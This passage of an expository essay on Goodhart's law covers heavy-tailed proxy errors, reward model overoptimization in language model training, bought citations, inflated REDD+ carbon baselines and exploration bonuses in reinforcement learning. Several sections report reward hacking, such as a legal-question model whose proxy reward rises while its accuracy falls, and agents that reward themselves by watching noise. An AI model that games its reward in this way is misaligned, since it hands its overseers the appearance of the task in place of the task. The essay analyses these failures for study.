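If the two quantities in the phone-line example are swapped, the error is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and one repair in a hundred is worth 100 because the crew has found a fix that hundreds of other villages can copy. A score above 50 then identifies exactly those repairs. The distribution of scores is unchanged, so the charity could not tell from the scores alone whether the high ones came from its best crews or its worst phone lines.

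The sizes of effects are often heavy-tailed, so it often matters whether the heavy tail comes from the error or from the property being judged. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, mention financial returns as an example. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, add that feedback loops may produce such tails, as when a video that many people watch gets recommended to more people. Many of the properties that judges want to infer vary much less. There is a limit to how sound a repair or how careful an experiment can be, but the recorded effect can be almost any size. In such cases the heavy tail probably comes from the error. When the property itself can be enormous, as with the value of an invention, very large effects may be the best evidence available.

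El-Mhamdi and Hoang turn this into theorems by asking what happens to the correlation between score and goal among the cases that survive selection. They call Goodhart's law weak when this correlation is near zero, so that further selection is useless, and strong when it is negative, so that further selection does damage. Assuming that the error is independent of the goal, they find:

- If both are normal, the correlation among the selected cases goes to zero, but extremely slowly.
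- If the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the expected goal rises to a plateau and stays there.
- If the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law (its probability density falls as $x^{-\beta}$), the expected goal rises and then drops back to where it was without selection.
- If both follow power laws, the heavier tail decides. The correlation approaches 1 when the goal has the heavier tail and becomes negative when the error does.

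The negative correlation comes from a peculiarity of power laws. If a power-law error exceeds some large threshold, the average amount by which it exceeds the threshold is proportional to the threshold. For a case with goal $g$ to clear a cut-off $m$, the error must be at least $m - g$, and the average score of the cases that do clear it is

$$m + \frac{m - g}{\beta - 2}$$

When $\beta = 4$ and the cut-off is 10, repairs that clear the cut-off score 15 on average if their soundness is 0 and 14.5 if it is 1. The less sound repairs need a larger error to clear the cut-off, and the larger the error needed, the more the actual error exceeds it on average.

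How selective a judge can safely be depends on how the goal and the error are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang write $\varepsilon$ for the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the goal. With a bounded goal and a power-law error, selection can start to do harm once the judge keeps a smaller share of cases than about $\varepsilon$. If the correlation between score and goal is 0.99, $\varepsilon$ is 0.14, so keeping fewer than the top 14% may already be unwise. With normal errors, the limit is roughly $e^{-1/(2\varepsilon^2)}$, or about one case in fifty billion for the same correlation. These are rules of thumb, and the power-law one depends on the goal being bounded. In an example where the goal also had a power-law tail, but a thinner one than the error's, harm began when the judge kept about one case in four million.

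If the error $X$ is independent of a repair's soundness, the selected repairs can't be worse on average than repairs chosen at random. A repair of soundness $v$ clears the cut-off $t$ with probability $P(X > t - v)$, which can't go down as $v$ goes up, so sounder repairs are at least as likely to be selected. Even the strong form of Goodhart's law then means only that the charity would have done better with milder selection.

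### Errors that go with bad cases

Independence is a convenient but often false assumption, and Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop it in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They also change the definitions. "Strong" now means that selection drives the goal to its lowest possible value, and "weak" means that the goal stays below its maximum. Power-law error that returns the goal to its average is therefore weak, although it was strong under the 2024 paper's definitions. They add a "benign" form, in which the correlation among the selected cases vanishes but the goal keeps rising to its maximum.

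Normal errors are benign in this sense, whether or not they depend on the goal, provided that the goal varies more than the error. If $a$ and $b$ are the variances of soundness and error, and $c$ is their covariance, the fraction that converts a score into expected soundness becomes

$$\frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}$$

Without the proviso, selecting for the highest scores can favor bad repairs even when there is no heavy tail. In the first example of the pumps, soundness had a variance of 1 and the error a variance of 4. If bad repairs tend to get errors that raise their scores, so that $c = -1.5$, the fraction is $-1/4$, and a score of 5 predicts a soundness of $-1.25$. A charity in this position could at least discover its mistake by sending an engineer to an ordinary sample of pumps, since higher scores would go with worse repairs across the whole range.

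Harm that appears only among extreme scores is harder to discover. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which the goal is exponential with an average of 1, the error is heavy-tailed, and large errors tend to occur where the goal is small. As the cut-off $m$ rises, the expected goal shrinks towards zero, its minimum, roughly as $(\eta/m)^{b-1}$, where $\eta$ is the smallest possible error and $b$ is now the exponent of the error's power law. With $\eta = 1$ and a cut-off of 10, the expected goal is about 1/100 for $b = 3$ and about 1/1,000 for $b = 4$. A larger $b$ means a lighter tail, so in this example the lighter tail does more damage, the opposite of what the case where goal and error are independent would suggest. The result depends on the link they chose between goal and error, but it shows that the weight of the error's tail does not by itself determine how much harm selection does.

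El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already proved that tightening selection can make the expected value of the goal fall without bound. In their worst-case example, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal, so the score looks fair to good and bad cases alike. Only the thickness of the error's tail varies, and the tail is thickest where the goal is lowest.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have been shown. The measure used to choose among versions of the system underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 draws of a setting that controls the system's behaviour, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The draw that scored best on the measure, at 61,099, had a goal value of 986, while the best available goal value was 56,539. The simulation is not compelling evidence about real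 recommender systems, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not present it as such, but it shows that even with a correlation of 0.8, the option that scores best on the measure can be far from the best for the goal.

### What happens to the things a score leaves out

When errors coincide with bad cases, it is often because the score omits something that competes with what it counts. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proposed a model of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), and Neth examines it from a philosophical perspective in *Against Proxy Optimization*.

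A state of the world in this model is a list of features, each with a lower bound. True utility increases with every feature, while the proxy depends on only some of them. Increasing any feature uses resources, and the total used must stay within a limit. Someone then moves through the states within that limit to maximize the proxy. If this process converges, every feature that the proxy omits ends up at its lower bound. Otherwise, lowering an omitted feature would free resources to increase one that the proxy includes.

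In Neth's example there are two features, $x$ and $y$, neither of which can go below zero. For the pumps, let $x$ be the flow of water and $y$ its cleanliness. The affordable states satisfy

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20$$

True utility is $x + y$, and the proxy is $x$ alone. In the best feasible state, $x$ and $y$ are both about 3.32, for a true utility of 6.64. Maximizing the proxy gives $y = 0$ and $2^x = 19$, so $x$ and true utility are both about 4.25.

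Whether that counts as harm depends on the starting point. If a charity starts at (3, 3), its true utility falls from 6 to 4.25. If it starts at (2, 2), it ends up in the same place, but its true utility rises from 4 to 4.25. In both cases, it would have done better to stop sooner. From (2, 2), the charity has budget left, so it can raise the flow to 4 without making the water any dirtier, which brings true utility to 6. After that, it has to sacrifice cleanliness for flow.

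The lower bound on cleanliness matters just as much. If cleanliness could fall to $-10$, the charity would let it fall that far to raise the flow from 4.25 to 4.32, and true utility would be about $-5.7$.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a general condition, called Compactness, under which optimizing a proxy does harm. It requires that, for any level of utility, the states that satisfy the resource constraint and have at least that much utility form a closed and bounded set, ignoring the features' lower bounds. They proved that Compactness holds exactly when, for every proxy and every level of utility, optimizing the proxy would leave utility below that level if the lower bound on some omitted feature were low enough.

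Neth argues that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it describes what would happen if the lower bounds were low enough, and they may not be. The example satisfies Compactness, yet the charity that starts at (2, 2) ends up better off. The condition is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a floor, and whether there is a limit to how bad things can get seems irrelevant to whether the charity is making them worse. If we map $x + y$ into the range from 0 to 1 without changing how states are ranked, maximizing $x$ still leads to the same bad corner, but Compactness no longer holds.

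He proposes two replacements:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every state that maximizes true utility, at least one omitted feature is above its lower bound. If so, maximizing the proxy can't lead to the best state.
- **Actual Balance:** some omitted feature is above its lower bound today, and every affordable state that puts it at its lower bound is worse than today's. If so, maximizing the proxy eventually makes things worse than doing nothing.

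Minimal Balance holds in the example wherever the charity starts, since the best state has fairly clean water. Actual Balance holds at (3, 3) but fails at (2, 2). Actual Balance comes close to assuming what it should explain, because the model already guarantees that the omitted features reach their minimum. But it usefully turns a theorem into a question the charity can ask about its own villages: would any flow of water make up for the dirtiest water a repaired well could give?

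Neth also calculates that, in the example, maximizing the proxy $x$ instead of true utility loses 2.40, so measuring and maximizing true utility is worth up to that much to the charity. Compared with doing nothing, maximizing $x$ loses 1.75 when starting from (3, 3) and gains 0.25 when starting from (2, 2).

The assumption about costs deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. A reader commenting on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objects that the model leaves no room for efficiency gains, where a better design improves everything at once. Starting at (2, 2) partly answers this objection, since a charity with money left over can improve both features. But the model does exclude complementary features, where improving one helps the other. The omitted feature falls to its minimum only if neglecting it saves resources. If dirt from a cracked lining also clogs the pump, neglecting cleanliness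 frees up nothing for more flow, and the charity would mend the lining for the sake of the flow alone.

### Large rewards at a small distance

Language model developers face the charity's problem in a form researchers can measure. Developers train a reward model to predict which of two responses people would prefer, then adjust the language model to produce responses that score highly. The score reflects predicted approval rather than the size of an effect in the world, but the same statistics apply.

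Because reward models make errors, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original language model. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each output has become:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Here $Q$ is the original model and $P$ is the new one. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Keeping the new model close to the original is meant to keep it where the reward model is reliable.

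Kwa and colleagues prove that this hope fails if the reward has heavy-tailed error. Some models then earn as much reward as you like at a KL divergence as small as you like, while being no more useful than the original. The construction is simple. Take the outputs whose reward exceeds some huge value $t$, and make them just common enough to occur with probability $c/t$. This raises the average reward by at least about $c$. The KL divergence is approximately

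$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P_0(t)}$$

where $P_0(t)$ is the probability that the original model exceeds $t$. Let $c$ be 10 and $t$ a million, so that the new model produces such an output once in 100,000 responses. If $P_0(t) = t^{-3}$, a heavy tail, the divergence is about 0.0003 nats. If $P_0(t) = e^{-t}$, which isn't heavy, it is about 10 nats, and choosing a larger $t$ does not make it cheaper. The heavy-tailed version behaves just like the original 99,999 times out of 100,000, which is why it is hardly any more useful.

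The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow during training. They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit, then gradually relaxing the penalty makes expected usefulness grow without limit. When they replaced the penalty with a plain cut-off on the score, a sufficiently heavier tail on the error again brought expected usefulness back to its average, so the problem is not specific to KL divergence.

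To see whether actual reward models have heavy-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues examined the rewards given by two open models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 texts written by a language model, the larger model's rewards looked roughly normal. On random strings, the smaller model's rewards also looked roughly normal, but the larger model's were harder to classify. They also searched for strings that the larger model would reward unusually highly. Producing the best one 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03, far from the large gain for little divergence that the theorem describes. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings, and light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them.

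### Overoptimization curves

By 2022 it was clear that more optimization sometimes hurt, though it never should if errors are light-tailed and independent. In a post on the mathematics of optimizing a proxy, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization could typically reach about 10 nats before the true objective started to fall.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used this model to label pairs of responses, and trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the labels. They then optimized against each proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

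They optimized in two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, and reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and on the proxy. Both curves rise and then fall. For best-of-$n$, the peak comes at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and the whole gain has gone at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then confirmed it up to 60,000, so this part was a real prediction. Larger proxies and more training data put off the decline. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked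 at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

Gao and colleagues noted that independent normal errors can't produce such a decline, because the expected gold score would rise along with the proxy, as soundness did with the complaint score. They attributed the fall mostly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, then keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

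Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and usefulness are dependent, which is compatible with that explanation. One of their examples shows that even a weak dependence can make selection stop working. Usefulness is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The error is zero except for responses within one standard deviation of average usefulness, where it is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. The error is therefore light-tailed and averages zero at every level of usefulness. Yet extremely high scores come almost entirely from middling responses with large positive errors, so further selection cannot raise expected usefulness much above 1.

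Later work has found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied newer methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. It found that the reinforcement-learning formula fits their results too, although a quadratic in $d$ fits about as well. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern for rewards based on written marking criteria. In a medical task, the score on a separate, harder test peaked at 31.2% around step 240 of training and then declined, while the proxy kept rising to 72%.

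Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the gain in true reward can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

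where $p$ is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, a larger $K$ does not raise the limit. Data help only slowly. If $p$ is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the logarithmic limit on the gain by about 37%.

They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As predicted, the peak gain grew roughly as the square root of $\log M$, but for the smallest proxy, a plain $\log M$ fitted about equally well. A model again took the place of human judges. The theory also assumes that rewards are normally distributed, which excludes the heavy tails that cause the worst problems in other settings.

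The rise and fall is common, but an imperfect proxy does not always produce it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the pattern as inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among outputs, including best-of-$n$. But *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that overstates every reward by the same constant still ranks all responses correctly, so best-of-$n$ does no harm. It also cites work from 2025 that describes other possible patterns, including steady improvement and immediate decline.

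*Better Call Reward* (2026) may have recorded an immediate decline in the accuracy of a model trained to answer legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. That is a difference of only 14 questions, so the early decline is uncertain, but the decline over the whole training run is clear. Of 320 questions, 141 went from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right. The model's answers also became longer, with more citations and more legal phrasing.

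During the early drop in accuracy, the KL divergence stayed below 0.01 nats, about a thousandth of what OpenAI had reported for summarization. Gao and colleagues had warned that a very small but targeted change could alter a model's behaviour substantially, and that KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how much different methods optimize. A KL limit taken from the summarization work would not have stopped this training run before its accuracy fell.

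## How can an event have large effects but lack the property they are meant to show?

An event can score highly on its effects without having the property they are meant to show if the record of those effects is false, the baseline is wrong, or the effects are real but show something else. Bought citations are an example of false records, and forest carbon credits have relied on wrong baselines. The third problem is easiest to study in AI agents that explore, because researchers can record exactly what the agent did and what it could have learned.

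### Buying citations

When one paper cites another, databases such as Google Scholar add one to the second paper's citation count. They record only the reference, so anyone who can get a reference published can raise the count, even if no researcher has ever used the work.

Many evaluators summarize citation counts with the h-index, which the physicist J. E. Hirsch proposed. A researcher has an h-index of $h$ if $h$ of their papers have at least $h$ citations each. Hirsch recommended it as "easily computable", since it only requires sorting papers by citations in an existing database. Manheim concludes that it was chosen largely because the data were available.

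One famous paper can't raise the h-index by much, which is an advantage over a plain total. But the same property makes the index easy to raise for anyone who can choose where new citations go. Suppose a researcher's six papers have 12, 9, 7, 5, 4 and 3 citations. Five of them have at least four citations, but only four have at least five, so $h$ is 4. One more citation for the fifth paper raises it to 5. Another five citations (one each for the fourth and fifth papers, and three for the sixth) raise it to 6. Together, the six new citations increase the total by 15%, from 40 to 46, and the h-index by 50%.

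Such citations are for sale. Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, searched about 1.6 million Google Scholar profiles for signs of fraud and found a service that sold citations. They invented a researcher, gave the profile papers written by AI, and bought 50 citations for 300 dollars. The citations appeared. At that price, 49 citations would cost 294 dollars and, spread evenly over seven papers, would give a person who has done no research an h-index of 7. Starting from nothing, an index of $h$ takes $h^2$ citations, so an index of 20 would cost 2,400 dollars, or less for a researcher who already had some honest citations.

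The invented researcher had no readers, so all of the recorded effect was false. One purchase proves that a market exists, but it is weak evidence of how many people use it. The profiles can't establish that number either, because a sudden burst of citations may be genuine.

Researchers have better evidence on how often editors pressure authors. A journal's standing depends partly on its impact factor, roughly the average number of citations to its recent articles, so editors have a reason to want more citations. Wilhite and Fong (2012), in *Coercive Citation in Academic Publishing*, surveyed researchers in economics, business and other social sciences. About one in five of the 6,672 respondents said that an editor had asked them to cite the editor's journal more, without naming any article they had missed. People with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, so the true share could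 be lower. These citations are harder to detect than bought ones because they appear in real papers by real authors and can't be distinguished in a database from citations the authors wanted to make.

### Credits for forests that were not in danger

A carbon credit is supposed to represent one tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the atmosphere. Projects can earn credits by preventing deforestation, an approach called REDD+ (reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation). Satellites record forest loss reasonably well, but the credits depend on how much forest people would have cleared without the project, which nobody can observe.

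Let $B$ be the baseline, the number of hectares that the project says people would have cleared in a year, and $D$ the number that they did clear. If each hectare holds $k$ tonnes of carbon dioxide, the project earns

$$k\,(B - D)$$

credits, before deductions for such things as clearing that has merely moved next door. Under the rules that governed most of the projects studied so far, developers estimated $B$ themselves. They usually did so from past clearing in a "reference region" that they had picked as comparable.

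Suppose a project covers 100,000 hectares of forest, and clearing a hectare emits 400 tonnes. The developer sets the baseline at 2,000 hectares cleared a year, and people clear 500. The project earns 600,000 credits, one for each tonne it is supposed to have prevented. If people would have cleared only 600 hectares without the project, it has prevented 40,000 tonnes of emissions, and the other 560,000 credits correspond to no reduction. The developer might justify a baseline of 3,000 hectares by choosing a reference region with a new road through it, and the project would then earn a million credits from the same forest.

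Writing $b$ for what people would really have cleared, the number of empty credits is

$$k\,(B - D) - k\,(b - D) = k\,(B - b)$$

The observed loss $D$ no longer appears, so an inflated baseline adds the same number of credits however well or badly the project protects its trees.

This can happen without anyone lying. Suppose the standard method gives the right baseline on average, but sets it too high for some forests and too low for others. Developers will make more money where it is too high, so projects will concentrate there. Similarly, a pump crew that can choose its jobs does best by picking pumps that have just had an unlucky quarter.

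To estimate $B - b$ in practice, researchers compare projects with similar forests that have no project. West, Börner and colleagues (2020) did this for 12 projects in *Overstated carbon emission reductions from voluntary REDD+ projects in the Brazilian Amazon*. For each project, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted mixture of unprotected areas whose past clearing had closely followed the project's. The projects' baselines were consistently higher than the losses in the controls, partly because deforestation had fallen across the Brazilian Amazon in the projects' early years. Developers who had extrapolated from the worse years before were in effect claiming credit for this regional decline.

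*Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work for climate change mitigation* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023) extended the work to 26 projects in six countries. Most of the projects had not significantly reduced deforestation. Among those with estimates of the credits they could expect, only about 6% of the credits corresponded to a real reduction in emissions.

*A global evaluation of the effectiveness of voluntary REDD+ projects* (Guizar-Coutiño, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports a more favourable result. It matched small plots of forest inside 40 projects in nine countries with similar plots elsewhere, and found that deforestation in the first five years was 47% lower inside the projects. But the reductions were small in absolute terms, because deforestation was low in the comparison plots too.

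A project that reduces deforestation can still sell mostly credits for forest it did not save. In the example above, a 47% cut would bring clearing down from 600 hectares to 318, so the project would save 282. With a baseline of 2,000 hectares, it would receive credits for 1,682, about six times what it saved.

Verra, which runs the largest certification programme for these credits, rejected the findings. It argued that synthetic controls leave out project-specific local causes of deforestation, and so badly misjudge what the projects achieve. In a rebuttal of the 26-project study, Mitchard and colleagues (2023) objected to its satellite data and choice of control areas, among other things.

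The objection about local causes is reasonable. If developers deliberately go where the danger is greatest, forests that look similar in the data may be safer, and the comparison will understate how useful the projects are. But a reference region has the same weakness, and the developers who chose it earned more from a higher baseline. In late 2023, Verra published a method that takes this choice away from developers. Verra now allocates baselines itself, using data for a whole region.

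### The noisy television

Bought citations and empty credits would disappear if the judge had perfect records and knew the true baseline. Other failures would remain, and AI agents provide an unusually clear example.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. If its only reward lies at the exit of a maze, it may wander for a very long time without learning anything. Researchers therefore often add an exploration bonus, which the agent generates for itself. Its total reward at each step is

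$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} + \beta\, r_t^{\text{bonus}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how much the bonus counts. The designer wants the agent to learn about its surroundings. Because learning is hard to measure directly, the bonus usually scores some effect of the agent's actions that tends to go with it.

A common choice is to give the agent a model that predicts what it will observe next, and to set the bonus to the size of the model's error. This can work well. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on such a bonus alone in 54 environments, most of them Atari games. In 75% of the Atari games, one version scored more points than an agent acting at random, although it was not rewarded for points. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, longer rallies leave more complicated patterns of bricks, which are harder to predict.

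The result depends on the agent's environment. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers, like architects and gardeners, are good at designing places that lead a curious visitor onward. In a few games, the curious agent did worse than the random one.

Prediction error is not evidence of learning when there is nothing to learn. Suppose an agent is rewarded by the size of its squared prediction error, and a screen shows $+1$ or $-1$ at random. The best prediction is 0, so the error is 1 every time the agent looks. A new room also produces an error of 1 on the first visit, but the model learns, and the error halves with each return. The total reward from the room can therefore never exceed 2, while 100 looks at the screen give a total of 100.

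This is the noisy-television problem, named for the idea that a naively curious agent could spend its time in front of a screen full of static (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021, *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*). The paper splits the expected error into noise in the world, bias in the model, and variance, which more experience can reduce. The agent should seek out variance, but it observes only the sum of the three.

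In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) distinguish a television that is already on from one that the agent switches on with a remote control. A well-known remedy for the first kind is to measure prediction error only on features that the agent can affect. This filters out a screen across the room, but not one that changes when the agent presses a button. Burda and colleagues warned that an agent causing the randomness can reward itself without making progress.

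*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) classifies watching the television as reward hacking. The bonus uses prediction error to estimate how valuable an observation is as information, assuming that the error will fall as the model learns, but it never falls while the agent watches the television. The agent measures the error correctly, and the error would not have occurred if the agent had looked elsewhere. The only problem is that the error does not indicate valuable information in this case.

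### Paying an agent to change things

Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020), in *RIDE*, dropped prediction error and paid the agent for how much its actions changed its surroundings. RIDE stands for "rewarding impact-driven exploration", and it is an effects criterion in almost pure form:

$$r_t^{\text{bonus}} = \frac{\lVert \phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t) \rVert_2}{\sqrt{N(s_{t+1})}}$$

Here $s_t$ and $s_{t+1}$ are the situations before and after the action, and $\phi$ is a neural network that turns a situation into a list of numbers. The numerator is the distance between the two lists. $N(s_{t+1})$ counts how often the agent has been in the new situation during the current attempt, starting from 1.

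The network is trained partly to predict, from the situations before and after, which action the agent took, so training does little to make it represent anything the agent can't influence. Raileanu and Rocktäschel also don't use the bonus to train $\phi$. If they did, the agent could get a larger bonus because the lists of numbers drifted apart, even though nothing in the maze had changed.

The denominator is there to stop the agent from going back and forth. Take two situations at a distance of 1 from each other. Without the denominator, an agent that shuttles between them for 100 steps earns 100, exactly as much as one that visits 100 new situations, each a distance of 1 from the last. With the denominator, the shuttling agent earns only

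$$2\sum_{n=1}^{50}\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \approx 25.5$$

while the other agent still earns 100.

Raileanu and Rocktäschel tested the reward without its denominator. In a maze of twelve rooms, the trained agent went back and forth between two situations and never visited more than about ten situations in an attempt. With the full reward, the agent eventually visited about 100 and reached the goal. An agent rewarded for new situations without the measure of change did no better and solved none of the tasks in the comparison.

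The discount makes shuttling less rewarding, but it can still earn more than exploring. If the two situations were five times as far apart as neighbouring new ones, going back and forth for 100 steps would earn about 128, more than exploring would. Whether an agent shuttles instead of exploring depends on the relative distances between situations and on how long it has.

In these mazes, change was good evidence of progress. RIDE was the only method that solved the hardest tasks, and the other methods got no reward on some of them after 100 million frames of training. In a smaller maze, its average bonus was 0.049 for opening a door, 0.018 for moving forward and 0.007 for turning. An agent has to open doors to get through the maze, so a larger bonus for opening them is useful. RIDE also worked with a version of the noisy television, a ball that changed to a random colour whenever the agent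 performed a certain action.

Raileanu and Rocktäschel recognized that the agent might seek large changes even when they are undesirable. They tested the agent among moving obstacles, where chasing them would have earned it large bonuses but a collision lost it one point and ended the attempt. The agent learned to avoid the obstacles. This is encouraging, but the environment penalized the harm directly, and a designer who has to rely on the bonus may not have such a penalty.

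### One alarm and two buttons

An agent can also earn a bonus just for being able to change things. Empowerment measures how much influence an agent's actions can have on what it will observe later. If $A$ is the action and $Y$ the later observation, it is the largest possible value of

$$I(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A)$$

over all the ways of choosing $A$. $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty about a quantity in bits, so $I(A;Y)$ says how much knowing the action would help in predicting the observation. If two buttons reliably produce two different results, empowerment is 1 bit. If neither does anything, it is 0.

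In October 2026, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, constructed an environment in which an agent that maximizes empowerment never looks at the one thing worth knowing. A machine has an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. When the agent starts the machine, it makes one permanent choice:

- **Inspect.** The machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring. Its display then stays off for good.
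- **Play.** The machine reveals nothing about the alarm, but the display stays on. Each time the agent uses it, one button produces the digit 0 and another the digit 1, in a colour that depends on a fair coin.

The agent can hear the alarm in either mode and knows from the start how the display works, so playing with the display teaches it nothing.

To compare the two choices, Viteri and colleagues ask whether an agent could use its history to imitate what it would have seen if it had acted differently. An agent that inspected can do this perfectly. It knows the rule for the display, so it can toss its own coins to invent the colours and copy the alarm from its own record.

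An agent that plays instead of inspecting can't work out the answer that inspecting would have given. However long it has waited without hearing the alarm, its history is the same whether the alarm will ring later or never. The correct answers in these two cases are opposite, so any rule for guessing must be wrong at least half the time in one of them. If the agent inspects with probability $s$, the lowest error probability it can guarantee across both cases is $(1-s)/2$.

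Empowerment pulls the other way. With the display on, an agent that is equally likely to press either button will see one of four equally likely combinations of digit and colour, so $H(Y)$ is 2 bits. Once the button is known, only the colour remains uncertain, so $H(Y \mid A)$ is 1 bit. The difference is 1 bit. With the display off, the buttons change nothing and empowerment is 0. It is also 0 whenever the observation comes from the alarm, which no button affects. Display and alarm take turns, so the long-run average is

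$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - s)$$

bits per step. This is largest when $s = 0$, which means that every policy that maximizes average empowerment plays and never inspects. The average reward and the worst-case error are also the same expression, so whatever raises one raises the other by the same amount.

The chance to inspect does count towards empowerment at the start, because pressing the inspect button would affect what the agent sees. But the agent receives this credit for having the option, whichever button it then presses. Weighting early rewards more heavily doesn't help either, since the optimal policies still play whatever the discount.

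Some other bonuses fail in the same environment. One rewards rare observations, giving $1/\sqrt{n+1}$ for something the agent has already seen $n$ times. After inspection the display shows only zeros, which soon bring little reward. Over 64 steps, an agent that inspects can collect at most 18, while one that plays and keeps pressing the same button collects more than 18.2. Over any longer period, every policy that maximizes the bonus also skips the inspection. A bonus for surprising observations also leads the agent to skip it, because the coloured digits never become less surprising.

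Viteri and colleagues disclose that AI models contributed throughout the work, including to the proofs, but the empowerment result can be checked by hand in a few lines. Its importance is more debatable. The choice at startup is permanent, and an agent that could inspect first and switch the display back on later would face much less of a conflict. The results also describe the best possible policies, which a training run may not find.

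The criterion is also strict, because it depends on the worst world. Suppose the agent initially gives the alarm an even chance of never ringing and, if it does ring, considers each further turn of delay half as likely as the one before. If the agent plays instead of inspecting, then after ten silent turns it will be 99.9% sure that the alarm will never ring. On average, it has lost very little except time by not inspecting. It has lost a lot only if the alarm rings late or if it needed the answer immediately.

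### When does a bonus reward learning?

A more promising idea is to reward changes in the agent's beliefs. Let $q$ be the probabilities that the agent assigns to the possible worlds before an observation, and $p$ the probabilities afterwards. Viteri and colleagues examined four bonuses of this kind:

- Information: $\sum p \log_2 (p/q)$
- Brier: $\sum (p-q)^2$
- Hellinger: $\sum (\sqrt{p}-\sqrt{q})^2$
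- Absolute: $\sum |p-q|$

All four favour inspecting the alarm when later rewards count for less than earlier ones. But a large change in belief is itself only an effect, and a second example separates the four. Four coins lie hidden, so there are 16 equally likely worlds. The agent can see all four coins at once, or it can see three of them one at a time and never see the fourth. The total rewards work out as follows:

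| Bonus | All four coins at once | Three coins, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Brier | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute | 1.88 | 3.00 |

The Hellinger and absolute bonuses reward an agent more for learning less. Each coin rules out half of the remaining worlds, which earns an absolute bonus of exactly 1 however many remain. Three coins therefore earn 3, while one jump to certainty earns 1.88. The totals for these bonuses depend on the length of the path the agent's beliefs take. On average, the information and Brier totals depend only on where the beliefs start and end, so an agent can't increase them by taking a longer route.

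Viteri and colleagues prove that this protection holds generally if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent initially gives each of them a nonzero probability. Any strict improvement in exploration then raises both the total information bonus and the total Brier bonus.

The alarm breaks the first condition because it could ring after any of infinitely many delays. Without discounting, every policy then earns the same total of 2 bits of information, because an agent that only listens also becomes almost certain eventually. A deadline or a discount makes the agent prefer inspecting again. The guarantee can also hold for some infinite sets of worlds, but they must satisfy compactness, a technical condition that rules out cases like the alarm.

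An agent in a realistic environment doesn't have a complete list of possible worlds, so designers have to estimate learning in some other way. Schmidhuber proposed in 1991 to reward the decrease in prediction error instead of the error itself. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, recast this as a question about the baseline. Their bonus is the current error minus the error that would remain after unlimited training:

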